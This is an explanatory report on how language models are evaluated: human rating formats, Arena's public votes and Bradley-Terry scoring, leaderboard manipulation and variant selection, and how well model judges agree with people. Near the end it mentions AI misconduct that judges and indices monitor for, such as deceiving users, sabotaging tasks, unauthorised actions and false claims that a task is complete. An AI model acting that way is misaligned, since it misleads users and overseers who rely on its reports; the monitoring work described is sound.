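Four rating formats are about equally common. Mei and colleagues found yes-or-no judgements in 26% of the papers, pairwise comparisons in 22%, agreement-style scales in 22% and numeric scales in 21%. Some papers used more than one.

People use scales differently. If one rater gives two briefings 8 and 6 while another gives them 6 and 4, their scores differ, but they agree on which is better and by how much. A pairwise choice removes this difference in strictness, but it also discards the size of the gap, so a choice between a 3 and a 2 counts the same as one between a 3 and a 0. If the form has no tie option, a rater who finds two outputs equally good has to pick one anyway, and the pick is recorded as a preference.

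A compromise is to show several outputs together and ask for a separate score for each. Hosking and colleagues cite an earlier study, RankME, which found that this gave the best agreement. They showed two outputs at a time because they expected five long ones to tire the raters. Ying and colleagues also collected scores first and derived preference pairs from them, which is safer because researchers can't recover scores from a single preference.

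Expert raters are clearly better for some criteria. Online workers, for example, did no better than chance at judging whether a summary was faithful to an article. But the specialists in *DeepFact* became accurate only after several rounds of reviewing evidence, so time and sources matter as well as expertise.

An ordinary member of the audience may be the best rater of taste and usefulness. An engineer can check the cost of the sea wall but is poorly qualified to judge whether an accountant will understand the explanation. *What Majority Labels Hide* notes that people's beliefs and identities can shape what they find offensive, so a panel drawn from one group may agree closely and still misjudge how others would react. Public voting sites go furthest in relying on ordinary raters, since they let anyone choose between two answers.

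The marks of 8, 7, 5 and 3 might therefore measure different things. If the engineers graded the technical content and Reyes gave a 3 because she couldn't follow the briefing, it is technically good but badly explained. The average of 5.75 would hide both facts, and adding engineers to the panel would raise the average without making the briefing clearer to Reyes.

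## What do public votes between two answers measure?

The best-known public voting site is Arena. It began in 2023 at the University of California, Berkeley, as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. By mid-2026, Arena (2026) reported more than 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes. In April 2026, the text leaderboard had about 5.8 million votes on 339 models, according to messengerbot.app's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026).

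The resulting ranking measures which answers Arena's visitors prefer on the requests they choose to make. This is useful to know and no exam measures it, but it is narrower than overall quality. The scores at the top are also now so close that small effects can decide the order.

### From votes to scores

Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also apply to sports. It gives each model a score R, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores:

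P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

With a 70-point lead, the exponent is −0.175. Since 10^(−0.175) is about 0.67, A's chance of winning is 1/1.67, or 60%.

| Lead in points | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 7 | 51% |
| 26 | 54% |
| 70 | 60% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A program searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena treats a tie as half a win for each model, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*. Arena also fixes the score of one older model because the scale is arbitrary, like that of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

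Two models can be scored on the same scale even if voters never compare them directly. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C, then A leads C by 140 points and should win 69% of votes against it. This assumes that strength is a single quantity. If A's wins come mostly from programming questions and C is the best of the three at poetry, the prediction may be wrong for both programming and poetry.

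IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, reports the text leaderboard for 16 to 22 November 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 ± 10 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1520 ± 5 and Gemini 4 Neon with 1513 ± 9. The models in seventh to tenth place were within 2 points of each other. By the formula, the leader would win about 54% of votes against the tenth model (1501 points) and about 56% against the thirtieth (1482 points).

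Voters separate models more clearly when they judge web pages than when they judge written answers. On the web-development board, the leader had 1824 points and the thirtieth-ranked model had 1638. If that board uses the same 400-point scale, the leader would win about 74% of votes between the two. This may be because voters can see whether a page works, while faults in a written answer are easier to miss.

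### Correcting for length and formatting

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly laid out. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group then behind the site, tried to separate these effects from the rest of an answer's appeal. It measured four features of each answer: its length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature, it calculated the relative difference between the two answers. For length L, this is

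(L_A − L_B)/(L_A + L_B).

An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. After normalising these differences, LMSYS added them to the regression that produces the scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Here σ is the S-shaped curve also used in the formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index, θ is a model's strength on a scale where one unit is about 174 Arena points, and each z is a normalised difference in style. The program estimates the weights γ and the strengths from the same votes. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which models wrote them, the weight on length rises, and models that usually write long answers get lower scores than they would without the style terms.

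Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS normalised the differences to a standard deviation of one, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gains the equivalent of about 43 points, enough to win 56% of votes between otherwise equal models.

The adjustment lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. A version of ChatGPT stayed first.

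However, the regression can't distinguish padding from useful detail. Suppose a model answers mathematics questions correctly more often when it writes out its working. Its longer answers will win more votes partly because they are better, but the regression will attribute some of that advantage to length. Every model that writes long answers then loses points, including those whose extra words helped the reader. Ana Reyes, for example, would be right to prefer a longer version of her briefing that explained each engineering term at first use.

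LMSYS acknowledged this problem, gave step-by-step reasoning as an example, and said it hoped to run randomised trials. Showing voters a padded and an unpadded version of the same answer would measure the effect of length much more directly. The adjustment can also remove too little, because its four features don't include tone, flattery or confident wording. The adjusted ranking is therefore best read alongside the original. If a model does well on both, formatting probably isn't the reason for its position, and a large difference between the two is a reason to read some of its answers.

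### What a vote records

Arena needs no reference answers, so visitors can ask for letters, jokes and advice as easily as arithmetic. Because visitors write the requests, there is no fixed list of questions for a developer to memorise. The mix of requests also follows what people want from the models, including people who don't write in English. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

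Most of Arena's requests are new, but enough are repeats to weaken the case for their freshness. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, examined 197,217 single-turn requests that Arena sent to Cohere's models. On average, about 20% were duplicates or near-duplicates of others from the same period. Of the December 2024 requests, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

Visitors are also an unusual sample of the public. Singh and colleagues say they skew towards software developers, who may pose more puzzles and programming questions than other people. One released set of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. In 2025 the site also limited a request to 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, which is too short for the engineering surveys for Reyes's sea wall.

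A vote does not record why the visitor preferred an answer or whether they checked it. The paid raters whom Hosking and colleagues studied missed many factual errors in confident answers, even though their job was to look for them. Arena's visitors aren't asked to look for errors, so they probably miss them too, especially when they asked because they didn't know the answer. But unlike paid raters, they know what they wanted. A programmer can also run the code before voting.

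The speed of an answer may also affect votes. O'Shei (2026), in *Gemini 4 Neon shows how speed skews arena scores*, reports another writer's analysis of Agent Duel, a different voting board. The analysis estimated that speed influenced votes nearly as much as capability did, because people often voted before the answers had finished. This is only weak evidence about Arena, because the estimate comes from a statistical model of one board and faster models may differ from slower ones in other ways.

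Like an average rating, an Arena score can hide disagreement. If model A leads model B by 70 points, it could be that every visitor prefers A's answer 60% of the time, or that 60% of visitors always prefer A and the other 40% always prefer B. In the second case, a reader in the 40% should choose B.

Separate leaderboards for different tasks show how a model's rank varies between them. In the November results, Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh on text and first on web development, though at different effort settings. A leaderboard limited to long professional documents would be more relevant than either to a town that wants briefings, and votes from accountants would be even more relevant.

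### Private testing

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under false names. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 such models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when the leaderboard for images was included. Arena did not require developers to publish every variant's score, so a developer could test many variants and release the one that did best.

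This can raise a score through luck alone. Suppose a developer submits 27 identical copies of a model. If a margin of ±10 points is a 95% confidence interval, the standard error of each score is about 5 points. The highest of the 27 scores will then be about 10 points above the true value on average.

Singh and colleagues ran a simulation that produced much larger gains, but their text gives inconsistent sizes, about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues set arbitrarily. LMArena's own estimate of the boost is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it finds that the boost disappears as new votes come in.

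LMArena's figure is a plausible estimate of the effect of luck, since it is close to the result for 27 identical copies. It is also plausible that the boost fades, because an 11-point boost should shrink to about 1 point if a released model collects nine times as many new votes as it had in testing. But the boost matters until it fades, since 11 points would have lifted the tenth model on the November text board to 1512, just above the model in fourth place.

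Singh and colleagues also tried the practice. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap and the gap is ordinary noise, but a developer would benefit from that noise by choosing the higher score. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, and their confidence intervals also overlapped slightly.

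When the variants really differ, a developer who releases the version that Arena's visitors like best will keep part of the gain after thousands of new votes. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. Whether it is a benefit depends on how closely Arena's visitors resemble the people who will use the model. A version that visitors prefer for its cheerful tone might be worse at drafting a contract.

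Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, argues that Arena's first replies missed this point. He wants each leading model to have a note listing how many variants its developer tested and what they scored. Readers could then tell a family of models that all score well from one lucky or carefully selected version.

The two sides also disagree about who was allowed to test. Singh and colleagues say the policy was undisclosed and favoured a few large companies. LMArena says that it published its rules in March 2024, that any developer can submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Cohere's models compete on Arena, and Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin,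 2026).

### Training on the votes

Testing on Arena also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data from the site's comparisons and Google 19.2%. On some days, a single model from one of these companies appeared in as many as 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use.

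LMArena also disputes the share of open models, whose parameters anyone can download. It puts their share at 40.9% and says the paper reported 8.8%. The published paper gives 29.7% for models with open parameters and a separate 8.9% for fully open-source ones. The total is 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the data helps by training three copies of a small model on different mixtures of Arena conversations and other material. They compared each copy with the same rival model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, the one with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, in the same order.

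LMArena points out that a model judge decided these comparisons, not visitors. The experiment is still good evidence that such data improves answers to this kind of request, at least as the judge rates them. It is weaker evidence that the gain is specific to Arena, because training on conversations is unlikely to help much with a multiple-choice exam. Other people's everyday requests would have tested that better.

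### Llama 4 and retired models

In April 2025, Meta launched Llama 4 with a high Arena ranking, but the version it released for the public to download was not the one that had earned the ranking. This problem did not come from luck or small samples, and the votes may have measured the tested version accurately.

Willison describes Arena's response as a "pseudo-apology" and quotes its stated policy of publishing scores only for the model that a developer releases. The policy protects readers only if somebody checks that the tested model is the same as the released one. A model's score can also depend on how a company runs it. In August 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena changed the scores of two image models to reflect their developer's own service instead of another company's.

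Old scores can also mislead, because a retired model's score comes from the requests people made while it was active. If visitors later ask more programming questions, the score of a retired model that was good at programming won't reflect that change. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired.

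Removing one model can change the order of the others. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task, with the second kind becoming more common over time. Withdrawing one model halfway through produced a different ranking of all four. They gave the simulated models very different strengths, so the simulation shows how this can happen but not how often it does.

After the paper came out, LMArena promised to label retired models clearly. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model collected 2,000 new votes. This would reduce the effect of luck, but it would not tell readers what the other variants scored, as Willison had asked.

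### How few votes can change the leader

Huang and colleagues tested how few votes they could remove from a ranking to change which model came first. In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another at the top.

Testing the removal of every pair of votes would take too long, so the researchers estimated how much each vote affected the gap between the two models. They then removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the scores to confirm the result. In both removed votes, the second-placed model had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other.

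Upsets like these have an unusually large effect on scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, a loss pulls down a language model's score in proportion to the chance of winning that the formula gave it. A loss to an opponent that it should beat 90% of the time therefore pulls 1.8 times as hard as a loss to an equal. A model judge used by Huang and colleagues rated both choices as untypical, though the voters may have had good reasons for them.

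The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the two votes were the worst possible ones to lose and the models were nearly tied. If 10,000 people vote and one candidate wins by a single vote, removing two of the winner's votes will change the result, but that wouldn't mean the count was badly run. In the same test on basketball results, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

On MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared questions with expert graders, changing the leader took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the carefully prepared questions made this ranking steadier. But the ranking included only six models, and they also found that rankings are more fragile when scores are close. We therefore can't conclude from this comparison that Arena's visitors are worse judges.

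In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) searched an Arena dataset of the same size and found that removing five particular votes, or reversing three, changed the leader. Moving the lower model so far ahead that the confidence intervals no longer overlapped took about 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets. Up to 30 random changes hardly affected the overall order.

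These studies give no reason to doubt that a model with a 200-point lead is the one visitors prefer, but they show that "first place" is close to meaningless when the leaders are nearly tied. In the November results, the gap between first and second was 7 points, and the combined margin of error was about 11 if the two errors are independent. Readers can reasonably treat those two models as equal.

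### Manipulation and safeguards

A high rank on Arena can be worth a lot of money, so some people may try to cheat to get one. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested three broad kinds of manipulation on a public set of about 100,000 past votes: dishonest voting, choosing requests that suit one model, and entering extra models to affect other models' results. Each could raise some models by 15 to 20 places, and a combination raised one model by 45.

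Those are the largest effects, and the simulated campaigns could add votes equal to about 10% of the dataset. Moving a model up two or three places often took less than 2%. The study shows what is possible on old data without the live site's defences, and gives no evidence that anyone has run such a campaign.

Part of the weakness comes from the scoring rule. Fleisig and colleagues explain that a Bradley-Terry ranking in effect follows the Borda count, the voting rule behind mean win rate. Adding other models can therefore reverse the order of two models, as C and D did with A and B. This can happen even when nobody is trying to manipulate the ranking, for example when one company submits many similar models.

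Arena removes answers in which a model names itself, which makes it harder to vote for a favourite model. Researchers have also proposed requiring users to log in, limiting how often they can vote and looking for suspicious patterns. These measures make manipulation harder, but a site that accepts anonymous opinions from millions of people can't verify that each one is sincere.

Arena has also found biases in honest votes. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of the conversations that visitors start with a single model into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Votes from these comparisons have counted towards the rankings since May. They tend to involve longer and harder requests, which partly addresses the complaint about puzzles.

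In these new comparisons, visitors favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if their developer had also made the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added both effects to its regression, as LMSYS had done with length. Correcting for position is safer than correcting for length, because being on the left can't make an answer better. The correction for a shared developer is less clear-cut, since a consistent style might help the reader.

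For longer tasks, Arena no longer relies on votes alone. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models that carry out multi-step tasks, using signs such as whether people download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask for another attempt. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which counts failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete.

These signs avoid some problems with votes, but they must be defined carefully. Arena's first score for steerability measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that was right the first time earned no credit, and making more mistakes gave a model more chances to earn it. In September, Arena changed the score to cover every turn it could assess. Its first measure of how well models use the command line had similar faults, partly because simple rules often misidentified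 failures. Arena now uses a language model to judge whether a failed command was the tested model's mistake.

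## How well do model judges agree with people?

Evaluators use model judges for narrow questions, such as whether a failed command was a model's own mistake, and for broader ones, such as which of two essays is better or how badly a model behaved over a long conversation. On several kinds of task, the best judges now agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. How much that means depends on whose verdicts the researchers used and how they handled ties.

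### What a judge receives and returns

To compare two versions of Ana Reyes's briefing, an evaluator could send a model judge this prompt, followed by her request and the two texts:

> Below are a request and two briefings written in response. Decide which briefing would serve the reader better, considering accuracy, relevance, clarity and depth. Ignore the order of the briefings, and do not reward length for its own sake. Explain your decision in a few sentences, then end with A, B or TIE.

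The judge writes an explanation and a verdict, and a program extracts the verdict. The order of the briefings can influence the judge, so evaluators often run the comparison again with the order swapped. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which popularised this method, counted a win only if the judge picked the same answer both times, and otherwise recorded a tie. If a tie counts as half a win, a model that wins 40 of 80 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 20 has a win rate of 62.5%. Evaluators can also put the verdicts into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of human votes.

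Pointwise grading, in which the judge scores each answer separately, for example out of ten, needs far fewer judgments than pairwise comparison when there are many models. For each question, comparing every pair among 50 models takes 1,225 judgments, or 2,450 in both orders, while scoring them takes 50. However, whole-number scores produce many ties.

One way to get finer scores is to use the probability the judge assigns to each possible mark. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, multiplied each mark from 1 to 5 by its probability and added the results. If a judge gives 3 a probability of 20%, 4 a probability of 70% and 5 a probability of 10%, the score is 0.6 + 2.8 + 0.5 = 3.9.

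### The MT-Bench result of 2023

MT-Bench consists of 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. Zheng and colleagues had six models answer them and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4, the strongest judge they tested, agreed with people more than 80% of the time, which helped to make model judges a standard tool. That figure leaves out ties, and agreement is much lower with them included. These are the results for the first part of each question:

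| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |

GPT-4's 85% agreement with people leaves out ties, which made up 36% of the votes. Some of these votes were on pairs of answers that a person or GPT-4 had called equal. In others, GPT-4 had reversed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, so the 85% excludes some of the judge's clearest failures.

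Agreement also depended on how much the two models differed in quality. It rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% when one was far better. A judge can therefore have high average agreement because of easy comparisons and still be little help in choosing between two leading models.

When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's explanation. People called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge can improve human decisions. The result may also reflect how persuasive fluent explanations are, since people in other experiments often followed an AI assistant that was wrong.

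### Twenty-one judges on three test sets

The largest follow-up is from June 2026. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used three sets of paired answers:

- MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons that people had judged.
- JudgeBench, with 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other is not.
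- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs in which one answer carries a label marking it as better.

The table gives raw agreement, kappa and rank by kappa for eight of the judges.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9%, 0.51 (1st) | 96.4%, 0.84 (2nd) | 95.6%, 0.90 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8%, 0.49 (2nd) | 95.6%, 0.88 (1st) | 94.3%, 0.88 (4th) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5%, 0.49 (3rd) | 79.1%, 0.55 (13th) | 92.1%, 0.83 (12th) |
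| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1%, 0.47 (5th) | 66.4%, 0.28 (20th) | 89.2%, 0.77 (17th) |
| GPT-4o | 83.2%, 0.45 (8th) | 66.7%, 0.31 (18th) | 88.3%, 0.75 (18th) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8%, 0.43 (17th) | 86.8%, 0.72 (5th) | 92.0%, 0.83 (10th) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0%, 0.41 (18th) | 64.5%, 0.29 (19th) | 82.9%, 0.62 (21st) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8%, 0.38 (21st) | 69.6%, 0.37 (16th) | 90.1%, 0.80 (15th) |

The judges' kappa scores span a much narrower range on MT-Bench (0.38 to 0.51) than on JudgeBench (0.27 to 0.88). A judge's rank on one set is therefore a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places from MT-Bench to JudgeBench (the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14), while MiniMax M2.7 rose 12.

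Some of this movement in rank means little, because the judges in 5th and 17th place on MT-Bench differ by only 0.035 in kappa. The same two judges differ by 0.43 on JudgeBench, which is far too large a gap to dismiss.

Norman and colleagues also ran 17 of the judges several times on the same pairs in the same order. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench (1 means identical verdicts every time). Swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. It almost never changed its verdict when the order stayed the same, so the order must have caused most of those reversals. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and reversed its verdict on 12% of MT-Bench pairs and 22% of JudgeBench pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less repeatable, at 0.958, but it reversed only 4% and 2%.

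The paper's own index of position bias is the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by one position, counting both orders. Qwen 3 8B scores 0.192, but reversals on 19% of pairs can't raise the index above 0.095 if every verdict picks a winner. Ties may also affect the index, so the reversal rates are safer to use. Among judges whose verdicts almost never change when a comparison is repeated, both measures identify the same two as unusually sensitive to order.

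### Why 85% agreement goes with a kappa near 0.48

Every judge's kappa on MT-Bench is 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they say is about one third when the three verdicts (A, B and tie) are used evenly. By their account, raw agreement of 80% to 85% therefore corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

The arithmetic doesn't support a kappa of 0.48 from 85% agreement. With chance agreement of one third, 85% gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. With only two verdicts and chance agreement of one half, it gives 0.70. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of 71%, which would happen if, for example, each grader favored the same side about 82% of the time.

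Ties explain most of the rest. The paper's raw agreement covers only the pairs on which the human label names a winner, while its kappa apparently covers all the pairs, with "tie" as a third verdict. The two figures therefore describe different sets of comparisons. Suppose people judge 100 pairs of briefings and call 20 of them ties, and a judge always picks a winner:

| | People choose A | People choose B | People call a tie |
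|---|---|---|---|
| Judge chooses A | 34 | 6 | 10 |
| Judge chooses B | 6 | 34 | 10 |

On the 80 pairs with a human winner, the judge agrees on 68, or 85%. Chance agreement on these pairs is 50%, so kappa is 0.70. The other 20 pairs are ties, which the judge can't match, so it agrees on 68 of all 100. Chance agreement is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 40%, and kappa is (0.68 − 0.40)/0.60 = 0.47.

The older MT-Bench figures fit this explanation. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.49 if chance agreement is one third. The 21 judges' raw agreement averaged 83%. Correcting that for chance on pairs with a winner would lower it by about 17 points, so ties would account for the remaining 22 or so points of the average 39-point gap.

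Results from tests without ties support the same conclusion. On RewardBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 95.6% should give a kappa of about 0.91, and the reported value is 0.90. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software specifications, judges and human reviewers gave yes-or-no verdicts on 852 criteria. A judge agreed with a reviewer 89.9% of the time (kappa 0.74), and the two reviewers agreed 89.6% of the time (kappa 0.75). *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests whether a reply commits a particular kind of violation, reports 86.7% agreement between judge and person (kappa 0.71) and 88.9% between two people (kappa 0.76).

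Norman and colleagues' advice to report kappa is still sound, but their gap does not measure how much luck inflates raw agreement. The missed ties barely affect a ranking of models if the judge's picks on those pairs split evenly, as in the example. But they matter a great deal to someone who wants to know whether two briefings differ at all.

Kappa can also mislead when the better answer always comes first, as it does in RewardBench's standard files. The correct verdict is then always "A", so chance agreement equals the judge's actual agreement and kappa is zero however good the judge is. Norman and colleagues avoided this by randomising the order.

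### Agreeing with preferences and recognising the correct answer

On MT-Bench, a judge counts as correct when it picks the answer a person picked. That is a reasonable test for tasks like writing a travel blog, but on hard questions people can prefer a wrong answer because it reads well. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses labels that don't depend on anyone's preference.

GPT-4o answered a set of difficult questions several times each, on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, all with known answers. Only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong were kept, and a correct answer to each was paired with an incorrect one. Because the same model wrote both answers, differences in style give a judge little help.

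Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a reversed verdict or two ties counted as an error. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with a prompt that told it to work out its own answer first. These scores are poor but better than guessing, because a judge that tossed a coin each time would choose the correct answer in both orders only 25% of the time. Tan and colleagues, however, describe the first score as no better than guessing.

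Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.9% at its highest. For the 2026 results, Norman and colleagues switched off or limited this reasoning in several judges to keep the conditions comparable, so those judges might have scored higher on JudgeBench without the restriction. The best two still reached about 96%, but under an easier rule that did not require the right verdict in both orders.

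Judging an answer was about as hard for these models as producing one. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the underlying problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored just over 64% on both. The two scores differed more in some subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly, while GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics answers (75%) than at producing them (59%).

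Errors by a stronger model were also harder to catch. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, and GPT-4o's fell from 56.6% to 53.9%. Some of the questions differed between the two sets, so the mix of subjects may explain part of the change.

The two kinds of test can rank the same judge very differently. Llama 3.3 70B scores nearly as well as the best judges on MT-Bench but close to the bottom on JudgeBench. A judge like that might agree with Reyes about which briefing is better and still miss an error in the cost of the sea wall. Another judge might catch the error but be unable to predict which explanation an accountant would find clear.

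### Is agreement between people a ceiling?

A model judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, though researchers often treat the human rate as the upper limit. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Suppose that on each pair of answers, 80% of people prefer the same one. Two people chosen at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a judge that always picks the popular answer agrees with a random person 80% of the time. Always siding with the majority doesn't make the judge a better critic than the people.

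Zheng and colleagues propose a higher limit, the rate at which individuals agree with the majority. On MT-Bench without ties, individuals agreed with the majority 90% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 85% of the time. If each person's own vote counted towards the majority, 90% is probably higher than someone whose vote wasn't included could reach.

On factual questions, a model judge could be more accurate than human experts. The specialists in *DeepFact* misjudged many claims when they worked alone, so a perfect judge would often have disagreed with them. On questions of taste, disagreement among people does limit how well a judge can match them, and the limit depends on whom the judge is supposed to match. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time, and a study could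 truthfully report either figure as agreement with experts.

### Different tasks and different people

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison across tasks. They had 11 models do the rating tasks from 20 existing datasets of human ratings, with more than 70,000 items in total. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, is unrelated to JudgeBench. They measured agreement with kappa for categories and rank correlation for graded scores. The last column below shows how well a single person's ratings matched the combined human ratings.

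| What the judge rated | Measure | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows the instructions | Kappa | 0.84 | – |
| The same, with deliberately misleading answers | Kappa | 0.58 | – |
| Factual consistency of summaries | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Quality of recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Quality of replies in conversations about set topics | Correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |

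GPT-4o's agreement with people averaged a kappa of 0.28 and a correlation of 0.50. Llama 3.1 70B had the same average kappa, and no model was best at everything. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help.

Some of the low scores are partly due to refusals. When a model declined to give a rating, as often happened with medical and safety questions, the researchers substituted a random one, which pulls agreement towards zero. This substitution doesn't explain the negative kappa on safety, which means that GPT-4o agreed with people less often than chance would predict. These models are from 2024, so the averages are weak evidence about current judges, but the changes in rank in 2026 suggest that agreement still varies between tasks.

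Bavaresco and colleagues also found that on graded ratings, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Narayanan found the opposite on 1,600 news summaries that both groups had rated. The judge, a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, had an average correlation of 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five online workers.

Narayanan's comparison is cleaner because both groups rated the same summaries, whereas the 2024 averages for experts and non-experts come from different datasets and tasks. But it covers only one dataset, and the experts saw each other's earlier scores before giving their final ratings, while the workers did not. The difference could therefore come from expertise or from the rating procedure.

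One worker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the workers were not answering at random. But their scores did not reflect the quality of the system that wrote the summary. The choice of system explained about 1% of the variation in the workers' scores, which is what chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores.

Using a stronger judge didn't improve agreement with the workers either. As judge models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, their average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but their correlation with the workers never exceeded 0.06. The experts' average rating predicted the workers' ratings no better than the judge did. Anyone who had validated the judge only against the workers would have concluded that it was useless.

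### Scoring long transcripts for unwanted conduct

Developers also use model judges to look for misconduct, such as deceiving a user or sabotaging a task. Reading thousands of long conversations by hand would be too slow. Anthropic's tool Petri has one model act out a scenario with the model under test, and a judge then scores the transcript. Anthropic has used it in the safety assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

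In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), three judges from different companies score each transcript on many kinds of conduct. With 181 scenarios and two models acting them out, each tested model gets 362 transcripts and 1,086 sets of scores. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many scenarios could provoke the conduct.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a related tool whose agreement with people has been measured. The tool takes one kind of behavior, generates many scenarios that might provoke it, and has a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

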